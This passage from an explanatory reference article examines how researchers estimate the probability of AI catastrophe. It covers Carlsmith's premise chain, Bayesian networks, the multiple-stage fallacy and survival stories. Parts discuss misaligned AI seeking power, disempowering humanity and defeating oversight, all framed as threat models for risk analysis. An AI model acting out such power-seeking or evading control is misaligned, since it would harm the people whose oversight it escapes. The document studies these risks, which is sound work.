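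The model turns the reviewers' disagreement on each premise into a distribution, then multiplies draws from the six distributions. It treats the premises as independent, so it recombines people's answers much as Froolow did. Without the added spread, its central figure for the reviewers is 9.15%, close to the product of their median answers. With the spread, half of the distribution lies below 1%. The model's builders take the distribution to mean that about 5% of experts would put the risk above 27%, but three of the twelve published reviewers gave totals of 30% or more. The pessimists gave high probabilities for most premises at once, a pattern the model can't reproduce if it draws each premise separately.

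The builders explained why greater uncertainty seems to make the world safer. Starting from Carlsmith's 5%, they widened the uncertainty around every premise, and the median probability of catastrophe fell to about 0.75%. The average hardly moved, because a few very high products made up for the many low ones. They argued that the average matters for a decision that depends on the probability of catastrophe, so the lower median does not mean the world is safer.

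They also explained why the same method works for aliens. An astronomer who wants to know whether the galaxy is otherwise empty needs to know how often the estimated number of civilisations falls below one. Greater uncertainty can make a result below one more likely, even if the average number stays high. With AI, each draw is already a probability of catastrophe, so a person who is unsure which draw is right should average them.

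The model adds outside views to Carlsmith's chain, meaning judgements that compare AI with other cases instead of working through the steps. These include the poor record of predictions of doom and the history of intelligent species displacing others. A user rates how strongly these comparisons suggest that AI is dangerous and decides how much weight to give them relative to the six premises. Two people could answer every premise identically and still reach different totals because one distrusts long arguments about the future, and the weights would show that disagreement.

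The builders hoped that a shared model would also help opponents talk to each other. They cited a long dispute over how to decommission oil platforms off Santa Barbara, in which they say a model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan. That is encouraging, but people could study the platforms, while nobody can yet examine the APS systems that Carlsmith's critics and supporters imagine.

Research fellows who discussed the model at a workshop found problems in the premises themselves. They thought the trillion-dollar threshold seemed unnatural because an AI might gain power legally or through quiet manipulation, without first causing a disaster. They also weren't sure whether spending on defence counted towards the trillion.

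The alignment difficulty premise caused more trouble because the discussants took it to mean that at least one dangerous system exists somewhere, which leaves open whether safe ones exist too. Anyone estimating the probability of the next premise then has to average over worlds where safe systems help defend people, worlds where every system is dangerous, and worlds where one system takes over too quickly for anyone to respond. Several discussants wanted to split the alignment premise into the chance that someone builds misaligned systems and the difficulty of building aligned ones. They also wanted to replace "advanced capability" with more measurable skills, such as hacking and economic manipulation.

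These criticisms probably explain the differences in people's scores better than the fitted distributions do. If one reviewer imagines safe AI systems fighting on humanity's side and another doesn't, their answers on high-impact failures will differ even if they agree about how dangerous a misaligned system is.

### From a chain to a network

A Bayesian network can represent the links that random drawing discards. It is a graph in which each node is something uncertain and each arrow shows that one node's probability depends on another node. Every node has a table that gives its probabilities for each combination of states of the nodes that point to it. For example, a node for competent institutions might have arrows to alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment.

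Such a network can fix the swap test. In the earlier example of the optimist and the pessimist, swapping the answer to the first premise closed less than half of the gap because they actually disagreed about the chance of a bad world. If the network had a node for the bad world, swapping that probability instead would change the answers to all three premises and bring the optimist to the pessimist's total.

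A network requires a longer questionnaire than Carlsmith's chain, which needs only six probabilities because each question assumes that the earlier premises are true. If a single common factor affected every premise, the network would need 13 probabilities, one for the factor and two for each premise. If each premise could depend in any way on all the earlier ones, including when some are false, it would need 63. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, lists the difficulty of filling in large networks, and of calculating with them, as limits on the method.

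The forum author TD_Pilditch combined a Bayesian network with simulation to analyse the risk from misaligned AI, taking most of the inputs from existing estimates and analyses. The method makes the assumptions explicit and shows what they imply together. But a network built from different people's numbers is a composite, like Froolow's simulated worlds, and its links may not match what any of those people believes. Finding a crux would require each person to fill in the whole network.

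Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, tried to avoid the long questionnaire by having language models extract networks from what people have already written. The system, built for a master's thesis, first identifies the claims and the links between them, then adds probabilities after a person has checked the structure. Two helpers mapped Carlsmith's argument by hand so that Meyer could check the system's version (*Preface*).

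Meyer expects that comparing such networks will show which disagreements lead people to different conclusions. In the chapter *Discussion*, he proposes adding a node for any hidden common cause, such as the culture of AI research, which might affect both how fast capabilities advance and how much developers invest in safety. His case for finding cruxes this way is theoretical, and he leaves empirical testing to future work.

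Small errors in such a translation could also create false disagreements. In the chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Meyer summarises Carlsmith's premises with probabilities of 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%. These aren't Carlsmith's numbers, and they multiply to 6.4%, not the 5% total Meyer gives. If a reader compared this version with another person's network, some of the apparent disagreement would come from differences between Meyer's summary and Carlsmith's report.

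Researchers have since applied Bayesian networks to narrower risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a separate network for each of several AI-assisted cyberattack scenarios. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that narrow risks suit the method because researchers can update the probabilities with test results and recorded incidents. These networks combine evidence about a risk but aren't designed to explain why two people disagree about AI catastrophe.

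A 2026 project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, came back to that disagreement with a tree instead of a network. Herrington, in *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, and his fellow participants divided the future into scenarios that can't happen together. A user gives each scenario a probability, and also gives the probability of doom if it happens. The total is then a sum over the scenarios:

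total = sum of P(scenario) × P(doom | scenario)

Suppose two people both expect an 80% chance of doom if a single AI gains power very quickly and a 10% chance otherwise. If one gives the quick scenario a 10% chance and the other gives it 60%, their overall chances of doom are 17% and 52%. Their answers would show that they agree about how dangerous each scenario is and disagree only about how likely each one is.

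## Whether long chains push estimates down

Garfinkel, Kokotajlo and Soares all suspected that splitting the question into premises had lowered their totals. If long chains push estimates down, part of the gap between two people's estimates may come from the method, particularly if one of them corrects for the effect and the other doesn't.

### Three claims in one objection

*The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a 2016 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares ran, is the best-known statement of the multiple-stage objection. Its main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, a statistician known for predicting elections. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, which made his overall chance a little under 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump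 had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the other two, while Silver's figures implied 25%.

Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably failed to update on the earlier stages. To estimate the fifth stage, Silver needed to imagine a candidate who had already beaten expectations four times, and he was probably still picturing the Trump of August 2015. Knowing the rule doesn't solve the problem, because people change their minds much more when a surprise happens than when someone asks them to suppose that it has. In an extreme case, a jar holds 100 sweets of a single colour, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The chance that all 100 are blue is a third, because the first sweet's colour determines the rest. Someone who learned nothing from the first sweet would multiply a third by itself 100 times and get practically zero. In the example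 of the optimist and the pessimist, the same mistake cut the optimist's total from 15% to 3.9%.

Yudkowsky also claimed that people avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. Each added step then lowers the product, which gives a motivated sceptic a reason to keep adding steps. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and somebody splits it into 24 steps. A person who gives every step 95% probably feels quite confident, but her answers multiply to 29%. To reach 90%, she would have to give each step about 99.6%.

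Finally, he claims that the outcome can often happen without every step on the list. A chain covers only one route to the outcome, so if there are others, multiplying the probabilities of its steps underestimates the total probability of the outcome. This objection would hold even if people judged every step perfectly.

The Trump example is weaker evidence than it looks. The Alignment Forum's reference page, *Multiple stage fallacy*, allows that a low forecast might have been reasonable in August 2015 and criticises only the 50% for each of the last two stages. If Silver had kept 50% for each of the first four stages and used the combined 74% that markets later gave the last two, his total would have been 4.6% instead of 1.6%. That is nearly three times as high, but Trump's win would still have been very surprising. A single outcome can't show whether the right forecast was 2%, 5% or 30%.

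### The case for multiplying anyway

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post in which Jeff Kaufman estimated his chance of being revived by cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can restore them. Kaufman listed a long series of things that could go wrong, and Yudkowsky called the result an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy.

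Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had conditioned on the earlier steps. His figure for his cryonics organisation going out of business, for example, covered only futures in which society hadn't already collapsed. He also thought the only serious route to revival was for someone to scan his brain and run it as software, and he gave physical revival less than 0.1%. He wasn't looking for a low number, since he had wanted cryonics to work and, before building the model, had chosen the probability at which he would sign up.

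He did concede that it is very hard to absorb a string of hypothetical surprises, and thought this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously. The first version of his model also had so many categories for "other" failures that together they gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for reasons he hadn't named. He had since corrected this.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay showed how hard the conditioning would have been. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become popular and successful, which would also make nearly all the later steps more likely. Kaufman would have had to look for such reasons at each of about 30 steps, and it seems unlikely that he managed it every time, however carefully he worded the questions.

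Kaufman pointed out that two examples can't show whether splitting a question usually helps or hurts. His example of where it helps is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to predict how many people who see an offer will buy. They estimate the share who get through each step and multiply, and he says this works a lot better than guessing the final share directly. But a business can count how many people pass each step and correct its figures the next month, which nobody can do for the steps to an AI catastrophe.

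Good forecasters also use the method on one-time events. In the discussion of Kaufman's post, a former forecaster for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters multiplied the probabilities of steps all the time. A commenter on Carlsmith's draft suggested that this might work in geopolitics because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and asking what else would have to happen between, say, a border clash and a war brings their estimates down to a better level. But the longest chain this commenter remembered using had four steps, and both accounts are recollections that don't measure accuracy.

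None of the critics denies that the chain rule is valid. Carlsmith warned that a single overall estimate can also mislead, by hiding how many things have to go right or wrong. He wrote that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and that some outcomes do require many steps. He even thought it might be worth expanding his argument into more premises, to bring out requirements hidden inside the six.

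In the forum discussion of Carlsmith's draft, Bensinger's first guess was that the multiple-stage objection was the "methodological crux" behind their different probabilities. Carlsmith doubted this because he didn't expect people who disagreed strongly with his total to accept his probabilities for the premises and object only to multiplying them. The published reviews support his view. All five reviewers whose totals were higher than his also gave higher probabilities for both alignment difficulty and disempowerment, so they would disagree with him whatever the method.

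Carlsmith also explained why he thought other routes to catastrophe mattered little. The timelines premise is fairly easy to satisfy, and the last three premises hold in nearly any future where misaligned AI takes power, so the premises most likely to fail in a future that still ends in catastrophe are those about incentives and alignment difficulty. Even if such futures made up half of the risk, which was roughly his upper limit, his total would only double to about 10%. That increase would matter to a policymaker, but it would explain only part of his disagreement with Lifland (30%) or Soares (69%).

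### Carlsmith's chain of three premises

To see whether the number of premises affected his estimate, Carlsmith redid the argument with the three premises that Soares later used. He gave 65% to timelines, 35% to alignment difficulty (now without assuming strong incentives) and 20% to deployed systems then disempowering humans on a catastrophic scale. The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%, the same figure he gives for the six-premise chain.

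This looks like evidence against the objection, because halving the number of steps should have raised his total if he had been shading each answer towards the middle. Even without any bias, the shorter chain should have given a total at least as high as the longer one, because any future in which all six premises hold is also one in which these three hold. But by this reference's calculation, the shorter chain gives 4.6%, a little below the 5.1% from the six premises. The two would have agreed if he had given the last premise about 23% instead of 20%. Since he seems to have rounded most of his answers to the nearest 5%, the discrepancy probably means only that the check can't detect small effects.

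The shorter chain also gives a rough idea of how much catastrophes without strong incentives add to the total risk. His answers to the two chains imply about a 15% chance that alignment is difficult if incentives are weak, so only about 9% of the futures in which alignment is difficult would have weak incentives. Unless dangerous systems are more likely to take over when fewer people want to build them, which would be odd, dropping the incentives premise should raise his total by no more than about a tenth.

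Carlsmith's check of his own estimate is weak evidence, though. He knew the answer from the longer chain before he wrote down the shorter one, and he had tried to make his probabilities consistent across all versions. He said the reformulations probably did little to reduce bias, especially since he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He also restated both chains as ways of avoiding catastrophe, but each of those answers is 100% minus the original, so they add no independent information.

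Soares's comparison of the two chains has the same weakness, because he also knew his earlier answers and expected the longer chain to give a lower total. A better test would give the three questions to some people new to the argument and the six to others, without showing either group Carlsmith's numbers.

### Reviewers who are high on one premise and high on another

In June 2023, the LessWrong author aront looked for signs of the problem in the reviewers' answers. Aront argued in *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) that multiplying stages makes estimates systematically too low, mainly because people underestimate how closely the stages are related. Aront thought other routes to the outcome mattered less. The main exception in Carlsmith's chain is alignment difficulty, because humanity might lose control to a large network of AI systems even if each system were individually aligned.

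Aront converted each reviewer's probabilities to log odds (the logarithm of the chance that a premise is true divided by the chance that it's false) and calculated the correlation between every pair of premises. To do this, Aront had to leave out Anonymous 2 and spread Soares's answers to the shorter chain over the longer one. Most correlations were positive, meaning that reviewers who gave a high answer to one premise tended to give high answers to others. Aront warned readers to place almost no trust in this result. There were very few reviewers, and the correlations aren't independent of one another because they all come from the same people, which undermines the usual test of whether a pattern is due to chance.

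The result holds up in a simple recalculation. Among the eight reviewers other than Soares and Thorstad who answered all six questions, 12 of the 15 correlations are positive. Adding Thorstad reduces this to 10. In the group of eight, the correlation is 0.79 between alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and 0.66 between incentives and high-impact failures. Aront had singled out both pairs. For instance, a person who expects sudden jumps in capability will probably find alignment harder and takeover easier, and a person who thinks society is bad at resisting strong incentives will expect companies both to build dangerous systems and to deploy them carelessly.

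Timelines correlate even more strongly with alignment difficulty (0.85) and disempowerment (0.84). A plausible reason, found in Aschenbrenner's review, is that a later arrival gives people more time to prepare. But with only eight people, about one in five pairs of unrelated premises would show a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction by chance. The exact figures could easily change with another panel.

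Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that the reviewers failed to condition properly. The correlations compare different people, and show that someone who is more worried than average about alignment is usually more worried than average about takeover. The multiple-stage objection concerns how one person revises her opinion of takeover when she supposes that alignment is difficult.

When the optimist and the pessimist both condition perfectly, the pessimist's answers are higher on all three premises, because he thinks a bad world more likely. His answers are also higher on all three when both forget to condition and repeat their first answers, although the totals are then far too low instead of correct. So who gave the higher answers doesn't show whether they conditioned correctly. The reviewers' correlations suggest a common factor, but finding out whether anyone conditioned badly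 would require asking the same person about a premise with and without assuming the earlier ones.

Aront also described evidence that people can easily overlook when they condition on earlier premises. A trader who bets against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer on successive days, and loses each time, should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing on the fourth day. She has learned nothing about Boeing, but the market has repeatedly been more accurate than she was. Similarly, a sceptic who supposes that the first four premises of Carlsmith's chain have come true should give more weight to the views on disempowerment held by people who expected those premises to come true.

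How far to move depends on how differently the two sides predicted the earlier steps. Lifland's first four answers multiply to 39% and Carlsmith's to 14%, so those steps coming true would be about three times as likely on Lifland's view. Suppose Carlsmith had started with a one-in-five chance that Lifland's whole outlook was right and a four-in-five chance that his own was. If the first four premises came true, the chance that Lifland's outlook was right would rise to 42%, and Carlsmith's answer on disempowerment should rise from 40% to 57%. His published 40% may already include some allowance for this. If it doesn't, the omission is large enough to matter, though correcting it would still leave him well short of Lifland's 80%.

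One reply to aront used a long chain to argue against long chains. The writer assumed that a very good forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first step, 80% for the second, and so on down to 50% for the sixth. These multiply to 8%, so the writer concluded that the forecaster's model is almost certainly wrong. The writer may have been joking, but the argument leaves out the possibility that an overestimate on one step cancels an underestimate on another. It also shows how easily multiplying probabilities can make any long list of conditions look unlikely to be met.

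### What experiments found about wholes and parts

One of the oldest findings on how people judge combined events counts against the objection. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Her subjects overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. In both cases, their estimates seemed to shift toward the probabilities of the separate events.

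Seven independent events that each have a 90% chance have a 48% chance of all happening. A bet on all seven is slightly worse than a bet on a fair coin, but the 90% makes it look much better. Someone who finds each step towards AI catastrophe fairly plausible could overestimate the chance of catastrophe for the same reason, and multiplying the probabilities would correct the mistake. Garfinkel's guess of a couple of percent might therefore have been too high, and his product of 0.4% closer to what his other beliefs implied.

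Practice doesn't seem to remove the effect. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) tested whether people judge combinations of events better after more experience with the separate events. With more experience, participants' estimates rose and fell more closely with the true probabilities, but they were still too high. Researchers who know a great deal about each step of the AI argument may still overestimate the probability of all the steps together when they give a single figure.

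Other experiments support Yudkowsky's claim about middling probabilities. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, studied a common procedure in which an analyst divides the possibilities into a list and asks someone for the probability of each. People's answers were too close to an equal split among whichever items were listed. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by treating every item as equally likely and then don't adjust enough for what they know. With three items, they would start at a third for each. Each premise in Carlsmith's chain is either true or false, so they would start at 50%.

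*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* sets out a model of this kind, in which an answer is a weighted mixture of the evidence for an event and a starting belief that all the possibilities are equally likely. A simple version shows how the bias would affect a premise chain. Suppose each answer puts a weight of 0.9 on what the person would say without the bias and 0.1 on 50%. Someone who would otherwise say 90% will then say 86%, and someone who would otherwise say 10% will say 14%.

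The table applies this assumption to Carlsmith's and Lifland's six answers. The calculation is this reference's own, and the 10% weight is only an illustration. The weight can't be much larger for these two, though, because with any greater weight even someone certain of the last premise couldn't have answered 95%.

| | Carlsmith | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the answers they gave | 5.1% | 30% |
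| Product after removing the bias from each answer | 5.6% | 39% |
| Total they would state directly, with the same bias | 10% | 40% |

Removing the bias hardly changes Carlsmith's total, because the bias raises his two answers that are below 50%, which offsets most of the reduction in the others. All of Lifland's answers are above 50%, so the bias lowers every one of them and reduces his total by more than a fifth. Splitting a question into more steps therefore lowers estimates most for people who think nearly every step is likely, such as Kokotajlo and Soares, which may be why they complained about it.

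The last row shows that the same small bias can distort one person's direct answer more and another's product more, so a mismatch between the two doesn't show which is wrong. If Carlsmith had this bias and answered the overall question directly, he would say 10%, nearly twice what he believes on reflection, because the bias also pulls a single low probability towards 50%. His product would be much closer to his considered view. With the same bias, Lifland's direct answer would be almost right and his product would be too low.

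It would also make the two look closer than they are. Without it, Lifland's product would be 6.9 times Carlsmith's instead of 5.8 times. Failing to condition can make estimates look further apart, since it lowered the optimist's total proportionally more than the pessimist's. So even if both halves of the objection are right about individuals, we can't tell from them whether long chains exaggerate or understate disagreement.

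### What people forget when it isn't on the list

The number of items on a list also matters because people tend to neglect whatever the list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a branching diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. In one comparison, experienced mechanics saw seven main branches, including the battery, the ignition, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". They imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group of mechanics saw the same diagram with three of the branches missing. Those causes should all have gone into "all other problems", but the mechanics didn't raise their estimate for that category nearly enough. Students made the same mistake. In tests of diagrams with four to eight branches, a cause also received more weight when the researchers split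 it into two.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the missing probability: people might not think of the omitted causes, might be unsure what "all other problems" covers, or might assume that anyone who draws such a diagram has included everything important. The first was the main explanation. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust completely.

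Carlsmith's chain is like a fault tree with missing branches. It describes one route to catastrophe and covers other kinds of power-seeking only with his allowance of a percentage point or two. The fault-tree experiments suggest that such an allowance will usually be too small, even when an expert makes it. This supports Yudkowsky's claim about other routes, but it doesn't mean the product of the six premises is too low for the scenario they describe. The mistake is to treat that product as the whole risk, or to add too little to it.

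A direct question can also push estimates up. A person who hears only "Will AI permanently disempower humanity?" may think of vivid ways it could happen and forget that companies might have little reason to build planning agents, or that governments might shut down a dangerous system after its first serious failure. Carlsmith's premises cover both possibilities, so some of the chain's apparent downward bias may come from people correcting that oversight.

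The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, so an event can seem more probable when it is described in more detail, even if the description covers the same cases. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes". Describing the alternatives in more detail likewise makes the original event seem less likely.

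Tversky and Koehler tested whether people were taking the extra detail as a hint from the experimenter. They asked each person to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of that person's own telephone number. Nobody could think the experimenter had chosen the number because it was common, but the average answers for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger when people judged the probability of a single case than when they estimated how often something happens. That is relevant to AI catastrophe, which forecasters can treat only as a single case.

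Support theory applies to a premise chain indirectly. Its examples concern lists of alternatives, only one of which needs to be true, while a chain lists steps that must all happen. But each premise is also a way for the catastrophe to fail, so someone who reads six premises has read six reasons why it might not happen. From support theory, we would expect her to find the catastrophe less likely than before. If Carlsmith had instead listed six ways for an AI to take power, we would expect the reader to find it more likely. In *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk*, Lifland similarly argued that Carlsmith's division of the risk may bias readers towards low estimates. A survival chain could produce the reverse bias, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* discusses.

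### From jars and cars to AI

These experiments don't settle whether Carlsmith's 5% is too low, partly because their tasks differ from his. People judging a series of draws from jars of coloured marbles can know the chance of each draw, and the draws needn't affect one another. Researchers can therefore measure exactly how far off their estimates of the whole series are, but the task leaves out the hardest part of the AI question, which is revising one's view of later steps after supposing that the earlier ones happened. Bar-Hillel's result shows that people can overestimate a combined event when they estimate it directly, but not that they would do better by multiplying conditional probabilities they had to make up.

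The car experiments are closer in one respect, because the mechanics had to rely on judgement. But a mechanic has seen many cars fail to start and could check an answer against a garage's records. Nobody has comparable experience or records for disempowerment by AI. Since people with more knowledge neglected omitted causes less, we might expect the neglect to be worse for AI. On the other hand, Carlsmith's reviewers had a long report with arguments for and against each premise, and people in the experiments had nothing like that.

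Fox and Clemen's result probably applies best here, because risk analysts use the procedure they studied and the tendency to start by dividing probability equally should be strongest when people know little. But not all the reviewers' answers fit it. Thorstad gave 0.1% on one premise and 0.5% on another, and Soares gave 100% on two, so at least some people in this debate are willing to use extreme numbers.

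A direct test would have to use the AI question itself. An experimenter could have people read the same report, randomly assign them to estimate the overall probability directly, through three premises or through six, and then compare the groups. That would show whether the length of the chain changes the result, but not which result is right, because nobody knows the true probability. To find out which method is more accurate, the experimenter would need to include questions of the same form with known answers, such as whether a new technology would reach the market, pass its safety reviews and then cause a serious accident within five years. The superforecasters did consider whether the product of their estimates matched what they would have said directly, but they all answered the same long version of the survey, so their replies couldn't have separated the effect of the chain from their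 own opinions.

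## Arguments that split the question by ways of surviving

All the chains so far list what has to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. In Carlsmith's version, six things must go wrong, and humanity survives if even one of them doesn't. Soares and Lifland both objected that survival may instead be the outcome that needs many things to go right. A shorter chain wouldn't answer their objection, since its premises would still be requirements for catastrophe.

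### What survival might require

Soares began by arguing that someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will give each premise a probability near 50%, so a chain of n premises will produce a total near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever its subject. That is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of premises.

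Carlsmith had restated his chain as ways to avoid catastrophe to help readers who think it virtuous to be sceptical and so give a low probability to any claim they see. Soares thought this did nothing about the number of steps. Any one item on the restated list is enough to save humanity, so the same cautious answers of 50% give survival a chance of 63 in 64. He wanted to see a list on which survival needs every item, and gave an example in which humanity reaches 2070 only if three conditions hold:

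- people have at least 20 years to prepare;
- alignment turns out to be a fairly easy technical problem;
- researchers take alignment seriously and handle it competently.

A cautious person might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said the numbers weren't his. He wanted to show that cautious estimates can imply a high risk as easily as a low one, and that anyone who trusts Carlsmith's chain should be able to reconcile it with a list like this.

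Carlsmith found the example helpful but thought its result depended mainly on the claim that humanity needs all three conditions to survive. For instance, a research community that wasn't very competent might still solve a fairly easy version of the problem. Suppose he accepted the three probabilities and thought survival certain if all three conditions held. To keep his total risk at 5%, he would have to put the chance of survival at about 94% when at least one condition is missing.

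Part of this apparent optimism follows from the 2070 deadline. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build APS systems by then. In those futures, humanity reaches 2070 without losing power to them, however hard alignment is. The real disagreement is about how well people can cope with a hard problem or careless researchers in the other futures.

Carlsmith's example of an outcome that really needs many things to happen was winning the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thinks a good argument has as many steps as its subject requires, and that if one underlying factor drives several steps, it should become a premise itself. In Silver's forecast of the Republican nomination, that factor might have been whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner. Soares agreed that some arguments need more steps than others, but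 he thought survival was the outcome with many requirements.

Lifland made a similar complaint by comparing the problem to a board game. A good player looks for win conditions, or positions from which she can expect to win, and works towards one of them. He wanted people to ask how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. In his final state, aligned APS systems stop anyone from building a misaligned one that could upset the balance. In an intermediate state, the main developers might have agreed to slow down, while weaker and safer AI systems help to police the rest and researchers work on alignment.

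Framing the question this way highlights the number of developers. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to consider whether a particular system or group of systems will seize power, whereas a secure state requires every developer to avoid deploying such a system. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of avoiding it, the chance that all succeed is 35% for ten developers and 12% for twenty. This could justify very high probabilities on some of Carlsmith's premises, although Lifland expected them to feel overconfident. If developers share methods and follow the same rules, however, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that all ten succeed could be close to 90%.

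Carlsmith replied that asking about a nearly ideal future would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people will misuse aligned AI. He accepted that his report could have said more about the need for a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity. Lifland answered that such a state has to be stable but needn't be ideal.

### Why equivalent questions get different answers

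De Morgan's law, a basic rule of logic, connects the two ways of framing the question:

not (A and B) = (not A) or (not B)

If catastrophe requires both A and B, then humanity survives when either one fails. Carlsmith's chain and his restatement of it are therefore equivalent, and anyone who answers both consistently will get the same total. Soares's list contains different claims, and by the same logic it implies that any one of three failures is enough for catastrophe.

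Both kinds of list can describe the same future. Suppose a catastrophe requires dangerous systems to be feasible and at least one of ten developers to deploy one. There are only two conditions, but any of the ten developers can meet the second, so preventing it requires all ten to refrain. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short reference page, calls a model conjunctive if a disaster requires several conditions together and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. It gives Carlsmith and Soares as the examples and adds that real disasters can combine the two forms.

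People may still reach different estimates depending on how the question is split, because they assign similarly cautious probabilities to the items on any list. Someone who gives 60% to each of three items will put the risk at 22% if all three are required for catastrophe and at 78% if all three are required for survival, even though the evidence is the same.

A list of requirements for survival can therefore inflate a risk estimate, just as a list of requirements for catastrophe can shrink it. Suppose a writer describes twelve separate ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, and a reader gives each a 5% chance given that the earlier ones haven't happened. The total is 46%. If she believed the chance of each was 1% but chose 5% because it felt more modest, her total should have been 11%. This mistake can be harder to notice than the opposite one, because people who say there are many ways for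 things to go wrong rarely give a number for each.

Failing to condition can also make an estimate of catastrophe too high. In the earlier example of the optimist and the pessimist, it lowered the optimist's probability that all three events would happen. If any one of those events were enough for catastrophe, her correct total would be 59%, and the same mistake would raise it to 71%. She would be ignoring that each disaster humanity avoids is evidence that the world is a good one.

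### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) starts from the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one of these two premises is false, and the paper describes four ways that could happen, which it calls survival stories. In two of them, AI never becomes extremely powerful, because the science is too hard (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). In the other two, AI becomes extremely powerful but doesn't destroy humanity, because its goals give it no reason to (alignment) or because people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight).

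Cappelen and colleagues use different definitions from Carlsmith, which affects the estimates. They consider the next few thousand years and define destruction as extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They would count an AI takeover of government that left people free in their personal lives as survival, whereas Carlsmith could count it as permanent disempowerment.

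They argue that each story faces serious challenges. A technical plateau has to rule out more than superintelligence, because millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities could also be a threat if they ran much of the economy and the armed forces. Limits on current methods, such as a shortage of training data, may delay progress for decades, but it's harder to believe they would hold for millennia. AI systems might also speed up progress by helping to design better ones.

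A cultural plateau requires a ban that lasts as long as the plateau does. Governments would have to agree that the danger is real, give up large benefits, and trust their rivals to do the same. Cappelen and colleagues think that AI accidents are one of the likelier routes to such a ban, but small accidents probably won't persuade anyone, and accidents large enough to do so are less likely. People would also have to blame AI itself rather than an operator's mistake or a fixable fault. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill over a million people a year and nobody has banned them. None of the bans or restrictions that followed past accidents has lasted anywhere near a thousand years.

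In this scheme, AI systems count as aligned if they have no reason to destroy humanity, even if they don't share human values. A system that cared only about obscure mathematics might qualify. But it would still need resources that people want, and it might resist their attempts to control it. Indifferent systems also aren't much use to the companies that build them, so developers would go on to build others.

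In *Defending Alignment*, a reply to the paper, Svarc objected that conflict doesn't have to end in destruction. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, yet most don't try to wipe one another out. Power is useful for many goals, but that doesn't show how much of it an AI system would seek or what it would give up to get it. Cappelen and colleagues answered that countries deter one another because their strength is comparable, and that people may have no way to deter a vastly more capable machine. They also said they had never claimed that alignment was extremely unlikely to succeed. That makes their position easier to defend, but their argument about power-seeking might then justify lowering the probability that alignment succeeds by only a few percentage points.

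Oversight has to work for as long as dangerous systems exist, and small risks add up. If AI had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the risk would be about 4% over 45 years and 86% over 2,000. These figures assume a constant annual risk. If it started at 0.1% and halved every ten years, the total would never exceed 2%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the annual risk would fall so steadily, because new capabilities will sometimes arrive before anyone knows how to control them, and developers will use any margin of safety to build something more powerful.

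### From stories to estimates

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the ones before it have failed. They use imaginary people to show how the results vary. The first four columns of figures give the chance that each story succeeds if the ones before it fail.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
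|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

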